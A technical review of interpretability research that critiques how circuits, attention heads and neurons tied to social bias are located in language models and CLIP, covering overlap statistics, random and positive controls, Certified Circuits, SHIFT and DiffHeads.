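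Sheng and Fu found that the measured overlap between two models' circuits depended heavily on how ties were broken. They took the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit and computed the Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both sets. Many heads had equal scores, and the code broke ties by head number, which favoured the same heads in both models. This gave an index of 0.666, which would suggest that the two models solve the task with mostly the same heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.028 for the same circuits and scores.

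Groups of connections overlapped by 0.163, against 0.155 for a random baseline that accounted for their scores. When a circuit was extracted twice from the same model, the two versions overlapped by 0.78–0.80, but in the sparse model random sets of the same size overlapped by 0.75–0.77. An overlap figure is therefore of little use unless it is compared with the overlap expected by chance.

Some conclusions were better supported. Sheng and Fu ranked three training conditions by the size of the resulting circuits, and the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented the attention heads differently. They also took the circuits for multi-rule proofs and ablated the parts that were absent from the circuits for the corresponding single-rule proofs. In the sparse model, accuracy on the multi-rule proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the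 task, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed above 99%. This is better evidence than the overlap figures that the ablated parts have a specific role, though the size of the effect varied widely.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Fixing the ablation and the comparison rule still does not guarantee a single answer. An explanation is non-identifiable when the evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example, a model with an input X, which is 0 or 1, and two internal parts, A and B, that both copy it. The output is 1 if either part is 1. A reproduces every output when B is set to zero, and B does the same when A is set to zero. Both circuits are therefore perfectly faithful, and a preference for smaller circuits cannot decide between them because they are the same size.

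More interventions help in this case. If the experimenter sets A to zero in the full model, the output still follows X through B, but the circuit containing only A wrongly predicts zero. Only the circuit with both parts predicts the results of intervening on either part alone. Redundancy is harder to resolve in a large model, where the experimenter does not know which parts to disable together.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the competing explanations of a network's behaviour in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 different circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates. Increasing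 the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations per network from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. These networks are far simpler than language models, so the counts do not carry over, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects larger models to avoid the problem has to show why.

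There is evidence that GPT-2 has more than one working circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for an IOI circuit that still worked with every other edge set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. Both circuits chose the right name on every prompt. They had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, compared with about 46 expected for two random sets of those sizes. Twenty circuits found with the penalty had 11 edges in common.

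Chen and colleagues conclude that the task has no unique mechanism and no indispensable core. Their results support the first claim better than the second. Much of each circuit seems interchangeable, but a small part recurs. The 11 shared edges alone gave over 90% accuracy, and three of them gave 86.7%. When the search could not use those three edges, it failed to find a good circuit for the whole task, although it found good ones for each of the task's two word orders separately.

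Redundancy among the same three edges can mislead a test of necessity. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. An auditor who removed edges one at a time would have dismissed all three as unnecessary.

The circuit found also depends on the scoring method. Li and Subramani compared circuits of attention heads and MLP layers found by EAP-IG and RelP. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, with an index of 0.56.

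### Plausible explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability pipelines can return plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment that produced a similar result. Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing thousands of locations at once.

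The paper's own experiments use probes, not circuits. Probes on BERT, an older language model, could tell positive from negative film reviews at every layer, well above chance. But no layer of the trained model did significantly better than 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The words already contained the information, and even random layers preserved enough of it for a probe to use.

For circuits, the paper relies on work by Méloux and colleagues, who also found many incompatible explanations in small random networks. That is weaker evidence about circuit methods on large language models, but it gives an auditor a reason to run the whole pipeline on a randomised copy of the model before trusting the pipeline's output.

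### Controls, new prompts and a second ablation

A matched random control compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing random sets of the same number of components. The sets should also match the circuit in other properties that affect the damage. An MLP layer usually matters more than an attention head, so removing a circuit full of MLP layers would easily do more damage than removing random heads. Li and Subramani's random sets avoided this problem by having the same mix of component types as the circuit. Matching the layers too would rule out the possibility that any components at that depth have the same effect.

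One random set is not enough, since it might happen to be harmless. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the standard calculation for B random draws:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of draws that score at least as high as the circuit}}{B + 1}$$

If ablating a five-head bias circuit lowers the bias score by 0.40, and 3 of 99 random five-head sets lower it by at least as much, then p is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.04. With B random sets, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1). Ten sets, the number used in a replication of bias-head findings discussed below, therefore cannot give a p below 0.09. Twenty sets can give a p just below 0.05, and 100 can give one of about 0.01.

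Comparing the circuit with random sets of components from the same trained model shows whether its components matter more than similar ones. Running the same pipeline on a copy of the model with random weights shows whether it would report an equally good circuit in a model that has learned nothing.

A positive control tests for the opposite error, missing a mechanism that exists. The auditor runs the pipeline on a model whose mechanism is known and checks whether the pipeline finds it. This model can be a compiled transformer or one trained to contain a chosen circuit. Exact edge patching failed such a control in the MIB benchmark, where it did worse than random scores. Without a positive control, an auditor who finds no bias circuit cannot tell whether the model lacks one or the method cannot detect it. Passing the control gives only limited reassurance, because compiled mechanisms are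 much tidier than the mechanisms language models learn.

Both controls can still make a circuit look better than it is if the auditor tests it on the prompts used to select it. Some edges score highly because of accidents in those prompts, so they will also beat a random set on the same prompts. Li and Subramani selected circuits on 1,000 examples per task and measured accuracy on 200 others. New examples from the same template are an easier test than reworded prompts, since circuits also vary with wording. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) found that an EAP-IG circuit for IOI needed 30% of GPT-2's edges to reach its best accuracy on ordinary held-out prompts, and 80% on prompts with distracting extra clauses.

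Repeating the test with a second type of ablation shows whether the finding depends on the first. Li and Subramani set components to zero, then repeated their experiments with average values and reached the same conclusions. In contrast, when Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI with two ablations and the same threshold, the circuits averaged 353 edges when the removed edges took corrupted values and 2,195 when they were set to zero. If the two results disagree, the auditor needs to decide which ablation matches the audit question. The nurse example calls for patching, because the question is how the profession changes the pronoun.

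### Testing the role of a component

A circuit that passes all these checks contains parts that matter for the behaviour, but saying what a part does requires further evidence. Researchers often say a head "selects" an operation or "carries" a concept when ablating it damages the behaviour, a probe can read the concept from its activation, and restoring the activation repairs the damage. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, added a stricter test. If a head really carries an instruction to add, moving its activation into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

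Quirke tested heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. One case from Qwen2.5-7B looked promising. Ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on clock-time problems and by at most 0.486 on any other type of prompt. Restoring the most important head's activation on the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from ablating that head, and a probe could identify the task type from the five heads.

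Quirke then copied that head's activation from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but a control that copied the activation from a prompt with the same operation as the target raised it by 1.338. The head was carrying general information about the prompt, so the first increase was not evidence that copying its activation had transferred addition specifically.

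None of the heads that Quirke put through the full transfer test passed. The test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task type. It included only attention heads, so an instruction to add might be in MLP layers or spread over many components.

The positive controls also leave room for doubt. Inserting a known task signal into a Qwen prompt that did not specify a task raised the success rate from 27% to 80%, but the same signal had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a small transformer that Quirke trained for the purpose, the method could override an explicit instruction 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. However, only one of three training runs had produced a signal compact enough to test. The failed transfers therefore do not prove that these models lack a portable instruction, though they do show that necessity,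 readability and repair together are not enough to establish that one exists.

In the equivalent test for a bias audit, the auditor would copy head A's activation from the nurse prompt into a different sentence about a carpenter. The auditor would call head A a head for gender stereotypes only if this made "she" more likely than copying in an activation from another carpenter sentence did.

### What Certified Circuits guarantees

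*Certified Circuits* addresses the concern that a slightly different set of prompts might have produced a different circuit. Its method works with any discovery algorithm. It deletes each prompt with probability p_del, runs the algorithm on the remaining prompts, and repeats this 1,000 times. After a statistical allowance for sampling error, the method certifies a component as in if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the resulting circuits, and as out if it is absent from more than that fraction. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out of the final circuit.

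The guarantee covers up to r edits to the prompt set, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one prompt:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

The formula holds because, if a run happens to delete every edited prompt, the algorithm receives the same input as it would have without the edits. With r edits, this happens with probability p_del to the power r, so a component's rate of inclusion can change by at most 1 minus that probability. For IOI, Anani and colleagues used a p_del of 0.95 and a τ of 0.90. Nine edits can lower a rate above 0.90 by at most 0.37, which leaves it above 0.53, so a majority of runs must still include the component. A tenth edit could push the rate below one half, so the certified radius is nine.

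The paper's theorem states that certified decisions do not change at all within this radius, with 99.9% confidence, but the proof shows only that the majority vote stays the same. In the IOI example, a component whose rate fell to 0.55 would keep its majority but miss the 0.90 threshold, so the method would abstain and the component would drop out of the circuit. A component on which the method originally abstained has no guarantee and could enter the circuit. Anani and colleagues have therefore proved only that a component certified as in the circuit cannot become certified as outside it, or the reverse.

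Some of the larger radii are also based on very little evidence. For two of the three language tasks, Anani and colleagues reached radii of 42 to 59 edits by deleting each of 100 prompts with probability 0.99. Each run then keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs would keep none.

The certified circuits performed well in practice. On ordinary held-out IOI prompts, they needed 13% of GPT-2's edges for perfect accuracy, compared with 30% for plain EAP-IG. On a harder version with new distractors, they reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for uncertified circuits of nearly the same size. Anani and colleagues chose the deletion rate and threshold that worked best for each task, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on a new task.

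Stability does not guarantee correctness. An algorithm that ignored the prompts and always returned the same hundred edges would have every one of them certified. The certificate does not establish that the circuit is necessary, specific or unique, and it does not cover a change of ablation or scoring method. In an audit, it would address the objection that a few hand-picked prompts determined which components the auditor blamed, but not the objection that a different circuit explains the bias equally well.

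## Where social bias has been located, and what removing it costs

The search for bias inside language models began with gender and occupations. In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2 sentences such as "The nurse said that", replaced "nurse" with "man", and measured how much of the resulting change in the model's output passed through each neuron and attention head. A survey, *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (2023), reports that a small part of the network carried most of the effect, and that some components strengthened or suppressed the effects of others. An earlier version of the work, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), reports larger gender effects in larger models.

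Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, compared three ways of finding the heads responsible for gender bias in GPT-2 Small. They built sentences from 17 templates and 299 professions, and looked for the heads that carry gender information to the last position, where the model predicts a pronoun. The first method patched one head at a time, as Vig and colleagues had done, and the second was ACDC. The third, DiffMask+, trained a mask to change the pronoun as much as possible and the rest of the output as little as possible.

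All three methods had five heads in common among their top ten. This is good agreement, since three random sets of ten from the model's 144 heads would have no head common to all three about 95% of the time, although all three methods used the same sentences. The heads were mostly in the last layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found them in the middle. Chintam and colleagues suspect that the data explains the difference, because the earlier head experiments mainly used sentences in which the model had to work out whom a pronoun referred to.

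They then tried to reduce the bias by training only the selected heads on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. They tested the result on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotypical than the other. GPT-2 Small originally gave the more stereotypical sentence a higher probability in 58% of pairs. Training the DiffMask+ heads lowered this to 55%, while training ten random heads made no difference. On WinoBias, a test about occupations and pronouns, training the DiffMask+ heads improved the score by only 0.9%, compared with 1.9% for the random heads and 4.6% for the whole model.

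Training only a few heads harmed general ability less than training the whole model, whether DiffMask+ selected the heads or they were random. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 17.5% with the DiffMask+ heads, 17.0% with the random ones and 44.2% with the whole model. Locating the bias therefore added only the improvement on CrowS-Pairs.

### Whether 40% of the edges is a small part

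Chandna and colleagues extended the search to nationality and to larger models, and scored edges instead of heads. They tested 224 nationalities and 320 professions, with two sentence forms for each. Removing the top-ranked 40% of edges lowered their bias measure by more than 90% in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2, from which they concluded that the bias was localized. A similar reduction in GPT-2 Large required removing 60% of edges.

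These shares amount to about 13,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, 637,000 in Llama-2 and 486,000 in GPT-2 Large. Hanna and colleagues, by comparison, aimed for circuits with 1–2% of a model's edges. An auditor could not inspect 637,000 edges, and a set that large would probably include much of what the model needs for any sentence. Chandna and colleagues give no figure for removing a random 40% of edges, so it is unclear how much of the fall depends on the ranking.

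The size of the fall in L2 is a reason for caution. L2 counts only positive (or male-stereotyped) words, and an unbiased model would still give these words some probability, so a fall of more than 90% takes L2 well below the level of an unbiased model. A model too damaged to complete the sentence sensibly could produce the same result.

The highest-scoring edges are not specific to bias either. In all twenty combinations of model and bias type that Chandna and colleagues list, the top edge runs from the last MLP layer to the output or from the input to the first MLP layer, and almost any prediction would use those edges. Chandna and colleagues also say the important edges are in a few layers, but for Llama-2 they name 14 of the model's 32 layers.

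### What corrupting the top edges costs

For the repair experiment, Chandna and colleagues used much smaller sets of edges: the top 400 in GPT-2 Small (1.2% of the model's edges), 1,000 in GPT-2 Large (0.12%) and 3,000 in Llama-2 (0.19%). They patched these edges with values from a corrupted copy of each prompt and left the weights unchanged.

They measured the side effects on CoLA, in which the model judges whether sentences are grammatical, and CoNLL-2003, in which it identifies names of people, places and organizations. Each cell below gives the percentage change in bias, CoLA score and CoNLL-2003 score, in that order.

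| Prompt form | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghan people are so | −35.9 / −22.6 / −20.4 | +8.9 / −3.1 / −6.0 | −9.2 / −2.1 / −0.01 |
| As expected, Afghan people are so | −30.4 / −18.1 / −12.6 | −71.3 / −4.7 / −3.4 | −35.4 / −0.01 / +0.01 |
| The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded | −21.9 / −0.7 / −2.7 | −2.9 / −6.4 / −0.2 | −28.8 / −5.7 / −6.3 |
| The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised | −19.9 / −2.6 / −2.8 | −1.2 / −10.0 / −1.2 | −25.0 / −7.1 / −3.9 |

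The best result is for Llama-2 with the prompt "As expected, Afghan people are so", where the bias fell by 35.4% with a CoLA loss of only 0.01%. This result is not robust to a small change in wording. Without "As expected", the bias fell by only 9.2% and the CoLA loss was 2.1%. In GPT-2 Large, including or omitting the same two words made the difference between a 71.3% reduction in bias and an 8.9% increase. The increase may come from ranking edges by absolute score, which also selects edges that suppress the bias.

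These experiments also lack a control with randomly chosen edges, so they do not show that the chosen edges were better targets than others. The measured side effects also depend on how the input was corrupted. For CoLA, Chandna and colleagues made the corrupted copy by replacing every noun with "XYZ". A deployed version of the method would need a suitable corrupted copy of every input, which is easy to make for a template about nationalities but much harder for an ordinary conversation.

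### "Us versus them" bias

*Localized, unstable, and entangled* adds the missing random control. The researchers used 660 prompts about 165 identities, such as nurses and libertarians, to find the edges responsible for positive completions after "we" (the ingroup) and negative ones after "they" (the outgroup). On ingroup prompts in GPT-2 Small, the score of a 30-edge circuit differed from the full model's by 61%. If the circuit scores below the model, it keeps the other 39% of the signal. The table gives the same calculation for the other models, and the fall in bias when the researchers corrupted the top 1% of edges or a random set of the same size.

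| Model | Ingroup signal kept by 30 edges | Outgroup signal kept | Bias cut, top 1% of edges | Bias cut, random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 39% | 31% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-2 Large | 14% | 24% | 14.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | 19% | 15% | 26.4% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 36% | 29% | 35.6% | 9.9% |

The reported gap has no sign, so a circuit could instead score above the full model, in which case the one for GPT-2 Small would reach 161% of the full model's score. Even if it scores below, 39% may overstate how much of that score the circuit recovers. If the other edges carried corrupted values, a circuit with no edges would still get the model's score on "Consider yourself abc. We are so", and the study does not subtract that baseline.

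The study's ablation curves plot the fall in EAP score, the estimate used to rank the edges, rather than the fall in bias, so they may overstate how localized the bias is. In GPT-2 Small and Llama-3, the curves fall by at least 90% within the first 5% of edges, which shows that a small share of edges holds most of the estimated importance. Corrupting the top 5% of edges in GPT-2 Small reduced the measured bias by only 5.7%. In Llama-3, corrupting 10% of edges removed no more bias than corrupting 1%.

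In all four models, the top-ranked edges reduced the bias by at least twice as much as the random control edges. This supports the modest claim that EAP finds edges with some special relevance to the measure, and it is better evidence for that claim than Chandna and colleagues offer.

Reducing bias this way also damaged the models' ability to use language. Corrupting the top 1% of edges raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by about 440 in GPT-2 Small, 6,300 in Llama-2 and 101,000 in Llama-3. For comparison, Chintam and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 24 for the intact GPT-2 Small on a similar test. Llama-2's score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible ending to a short passage, fell by 64.2%.

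*Localized, unstable, and entangled* attributes this damage to the overlap between bias pathways and general language processing. But corrupting random edges did comparable or greater harm, lowering Llama-2's HellaSwag score by 65.6% and raising GPT-2 Small's perplexity by more than a million. A simpler explanation is that corrupting this many active edges disables the model, whichever edges are chosen. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the bias could be removed with less damage.

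It is also unclear whether these circuits concern "us versus them" at all. The preferred set-up replaces the named identity with "abc" and uses the same pronoun in both prompts, so the comparison finds edges that respond to the identity, not to the difference between "we" and "they".

Under the study's formula, a higher L1 score means more positive words, yet outgroup prompts score higher than ingroup prompts in every model (0.293 against 0.277 in GPT-2 Small). Unless the table reverses the sign for outgroups, the next-word measure does not show the bias that the circuits are supposed to explain. The expected bias does appear in 30-token continuations, where GPT-2 Small's average sentiment score is 0.227 for ingroups and 0.168 for outgroups, but the researchers did not trace circuits for those.

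### Circuits that change with wording and training

An auditor who has located a bias in one sentence needs to know whether the same edges matter in others. Chandna and colleagues found minimal overlap between the top edges for "Afghan people are so" and "As expected, Afghan people are so", although the two mean nearly the same thing. For gender, they found substantial overlap between two sentences, although one is about a mistake and the other about a miracle. Nationality bias and gender bias shared few or no edges. The overlaps are shown as heat maps, and the text describes them only in words.

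Part of the instability in the GPT-2 models may come from how the researchers grouped the prompts. Separately for each sentence form, they sorted nationalities by whether the model's completions were mostly positive or mostly negative. Adding "As expected" increased the positive group from 92 to 141 nationalities in GPT-2 Small and reduced it from 139 to 69 in GPT-2 Large, so the circuits being compared came from partly different lists of nationalities. This explanation is less likely for Llama-2, which had 216 nationalities in the positive group for both forms.

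*Localized, unstable, and entangled* found that ingroup and outgroup circuits shared 76% of their top 300 edges in GPT-2 Small, 69% in GPT-2 Large, 51% in Llama-2 and 33% in Llama-3. Random sets of edges would share less than 1% in every model. The decline does not establish a trend with scale, because the models also differ in design and training data.

Both studies also fine-tuned their models on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the biases they examined. Chandna and colleagues saw noticeable changes in the top edges of all three models, although they say the bias did not change. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its ingroup edges and 88% of its outgroup edges. GPT-2 Large kept 10% of its outgroup edges, Llama-2 kept 2% of its ingroup edges, and Llama-3 kept about half of each type.

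Training meant to remove the bias did not always change the edges more. The second study combined instruction training with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. GPT-2 Small kept 98% of its top edges, and the study concludes from this that debiasing can change behaviour without changing which edges rank highest. Llama-3 kept none of its ingroup edges but 84% of the edges in a circuit computed from ingroup and outgroup prompts together. Both results are hard to reconcile with a stable circuit, since the combined circuit uses the same ingroup prompts.

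Neither study provides a baseline for these figures from repeated extraction on an unchanged model. Sheng and Fu's repeated extractions, on a different task, overlapped by only 0.78–0.80, so small changes after training may be noise, though a fall to 2% probably is not. The more serious problem for an auditor checking a repair is that either the edges or the bias can change without the other. Comparing the top edges before and after training therefore cannot replace measuring the behaviour again, and an auditor who wants to monitor particular edges has to locate them again after every update.

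### Single neurons and single heads

Studying smaller units, such as neurons, does not necessarily locate bias more clearly. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) looked for neurons in GPT-2 Small that respond to stereotypes. The study used StereoSet, a collection of sentences with stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and unrelated endings. For each neuron, D'Souza divided its activation on the stereotype by its activation on each of the other two endings and averaged the ratios. The largest average was about 708,000.

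A ratio this large can arise from a tiny denominator, so it doesn't show that a neuron is dedicated to a stereotype. A neuron with an activation of 0.7 on the stereotype and 0.000001 on the alternative has a ratio of 700,000, although 0.7 may be an ordinary value for it. When D'Souza set the top 100 neurons of each of three kinds to zero, one at a time, the likelihood of the stereotypical ending fell by an average of only 0.01–0.03%. The largest fall was 0.71%, and between 41% and 51% of the ablations made the stereotypical ending more likely.

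D'Souza next trained a probe to tell stereotypical from anti-stereotypical sentences using the outputs of the attention heads. It reached 73% accuracy on GPT-2 Small and 80% on Llama 3.2 1B. Removing about 5% of the neurons from the probe's input, starting with the most useful, reduced its accuracy to chance. But when D'Souza ablated the most useful neurons together in the models, how often the models preferred the stereotype barely changed, from 56.0% to 55.9% of cases in GPT-2 Small and from 58.2% to 57.7% in Llama.

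D'Souza attributes this to many other components carrying the same information. Alternatively, the probe may have relied on neurons that the model does not use to choose its words. A second probe supports this doubt, because it reached 73% on GPT-2 Small from the input embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them. The first probe may therefore have been detecting little more than the words in the sentence.

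CLIP, an image model that matches pictures with text, provides a more successful example. An auditor can use it to classify photographs by occupation. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) tested it on 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations. CLIP labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers looked for heads whose output for an occupation pointed towards descriptions such as "woman" or "man" in the space that CLIP uses for both images and text.

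Researchers selected four of a model's 384 attention heads and replaced each one's output with its average over all the images. They measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 when predictions are unrelated to gender and 1 when the association is as strong as possible. V fell from 0.381 to 0.362, while accuracy rose slightly, from 64.3% to 64.7%. Doing the same to ten random sets of four heads from the same layers left V at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002.

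The effect was stronger for doctors, where V fell from 0.399 to 0.212. One head in the last layer accounted for 87% of that reduction. Ablating all four heads raised the share of female doctors that CLIP recognized as doctors from 13.4% to 29.6%. But accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 percentage points, because the same signal had been helping CLIP recognize nurses. Yasser and colleagues therefore treat ablation as a way to diagnose the bias rather than repair it.

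Age bias was harder to locate than gender bias. CLIP correctly identified 89.3% of young guards but only 44.8% of older ones. Ablating the three heads selected for age left this gap almost unchanged and raised V for guards from 0.238 to 0.247. Over all occupations, V fell only from 0.224 to 0.222. Age bias may be more spread out than gender bias, but it was also less common, with significant differences in 7 occupations compared with 19 for gender. The guard test included only 29 older people, and the selection method may suit gender better.

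The evidence for the gender heads also has a weakness. Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of selection thresholds on the same images they used in the final test, and kept the combination that reduced bias most without lowering accuracy. The random sets of heads used for comparison were not chosen this way. A fairer comparison would pick the best of many random sets by the same method, or test the selected heads on new photographs. The selection is less likely to explain the large effect of a single head on doctors, because the thresholds were chosen for their effect across all occupations.

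### Removing a gender shortcut from a classifier

The strongest positive result comes from SHIFT, a method that lets a person judge what each part represents before removing it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders and used them to repair a classifier that had learned the wrong thing from its training data.

Marks and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, to decide from a short biography whether a person was a professor or a nurse. The biographies came from the Bias in Bios dataset. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could succeed by detecting gender and ignoring profession. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

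They then found the features that most affected each classifier's decisions, 67 in Pythia and 46 in Gemma, and interpreted each one by looking at the texts that activated it most strongly and the words it promoted. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to profession, for example because a feature promoted female-associated language, and set those features to zero. They then retrained the linear classifier on the same biased training set, with those features still at zero.

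The table gives test accuracy in percent. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. "Worst" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession / gender / worst | Gemma: profession / gender / worst |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 / 87.4 / 24.4 | 67.7 / 81.9 / 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 / 87.5 / 24.4 | 67.3 / 82.3 / 18.0 |
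| Neurons removed, chosen with test labels | 75.5 / 73.2 / 41.5 | 65.1 / 84.3 / 5.6 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 54.0 / 76.0 | 76.0 / 51.5 / 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 / 52.0 / 89.0 | 95.0 / 52.4 / 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 / 49.4 / 91.9 | 95.0 / 50.6 / 93.1 |

After retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any balanced labels. Removing the same number of random features did nothing, so the choice of features mattered. Marks and colleagues also tried removing neurons, using the balanced labels to choose them, but this worked much worse because the neurons that carried information about gender also carried information about profession. In Gemma, removing the features did some damage at first, but retraining repaired it. Retraining was also a demanding test of the removal, because the classifier did not return to using gender even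 though doing so would still have helped it fit the training data.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the test on three language models, using a different method, CircuitLasso, to find the features. CircuitLasso matched or slightly exceeded SHIFT's accuracy on professions and kept the gender score near 50%. It also used fewer features and ran faster.

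The main objection is that the task may be too easy to need a circuit. The blog post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes a rerun of the Pythia experiment in which ten embedding-layer features, which respond to individual words, accounted for most of the effect. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% accuracy overall, but only 58.5% for the worst group.

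They then deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased training data, without using any features. A classifier trained on an early layer of Pythia reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% for the worst group, about as good as SHIFT with retraining. On the later layer that Marks and colleagues had used, deleting the words gave only 86.5%. The researchers conclude that the dataset is a poor test of SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method.

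In the discussion below *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, one commenter accepts the criticism but points out that a developer must already know gender is the shortcut in order to delete gendered words, whereas inspecting the features can reveal a shortcut nobody had noticed. That advantage matters for audits, but experiments on Bias in Bios can't measure how often it would arise, because the researchers put the shortcut into the training data themselves.

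## Whether heads selected for bias measure bias

One way to study bias in a chat model's free-form answers is to have a second model label each answer fair or unfair, then look for attention heads that are more active in the unfair ones. But free-form answers differ in many ways at once, unlike two prompts that differ only in a swap of "nurse" for "carpenter". If unfair answers also tend to be shorter or worded differently, the heads may be responding to length or wording rather than unfairness.

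### How DiffHeads selects and masks heads

Han, Song and colleagues introduced DiffHeads, a method of this kind, in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads* (October 2025; a version later appeared in Findings of ACL 2026). They collected 2,516 questions that ask a model to choose between two groups, such as "Who do you think is more trustworthy? Men or women." They asked each question with a direct prompt, which told the model to answer without reasoning, and with a chain-of-thought prompt, which told it to think step by step. Across eight models, an average of 51.8% of answers were unfair with the direct prompt and 9.4% with chain of thought. They attribute this gap to a small set of "bias heads" that direct prompts activate and that stay mostly dormant when the model reasons.

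The judge, Qwen-2.5 14B, counts an answer as fair if the model refuses to choose and as unfair if it picks a group. In one published example, the model says that women are more likely to take on caregiving roles and discusses the history. The judge calls this unfair because the answer favours one group. The label therefore depends mostly on whether the model picked a group, which is not quite the same as whether it expressed a stereotype.

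DiffHeads then scores every head h on each answer:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\left[(W_h z_{r,h})^{\top}\,\bar{v}\right]_+^2$$

R is the set of tokens in the answer, and W_h z_{r,h} is what the head adds to the residual stream at token r. The reference vector v̄ is an average taken from the first few tokens of the same answer. The plus sign means negative values become zero. If an answer had two tokens, and the head's contributions had products of 0.6 and −0.3 with the reference vector, the score would be (0.36 + 0)/2 = 0.18. A high score means the head pushes the answer in the direction it began in.

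The scores are standardised within each layer. DiffHeads selects the heads that rank among the top k on unfair answers but not on fair ones, and sets their outputs to zero whenever the model answers. The table gives the percentage of answers to direct prompts that were unfair. In the two-turn version, the user asks who is more trustworthy in one message and names the groups in the next.

| Model and dialogue | Original | Random heads masked | DiffHeads |
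|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, one turn | 57.9 | 68.1 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, one turn | 31.7 | 27.7 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, two turns | 47.5 | 65.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, two turns | 83.1 | 85.3 | 53.6 |

These reductions are large, and random masking did not reproduce them. Han and colleagues call the effect on the models' other abilities minimal, although Llama's score fell by 4.2 percentage points on a mathematics test and 6.7 on a knowledge test.

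The evidence that the heads are dormant during reasoning is weaker. In a preliminary test on Qwen's last layer, masking the unfair heads changed the unfairness score by up to 18 points with direct prompts and up to 60 with chain of thought. If the heads were dormant during reasoning, masking them should have had less effect with chain of thought. The graph shows only the size of each change, but Han and colleagues describe both as increases in unfairness, whereas removing bias heads should reduce it.

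### A misleading match with response length

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, November 2026) audited the method by rebuilding it for the same two models. The rebuilt version used 60 questions in both prompt styles and added a role-play persona that encouraged the models to choose. It replaced the judge model with rules applied to the first 250 characters of each answer. The rules labelled an answer unfair if it committed to one group, fair if it declined or hedged, and unclassifiable otherwise.

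The behaviour that DiffHeads tries to explain did reappear. With direct prompts, 80.0% of Qwen's classifiable answers and 77.8% of Llama's were unfair, compared with 22.5% and 16.7% with chain of thought.

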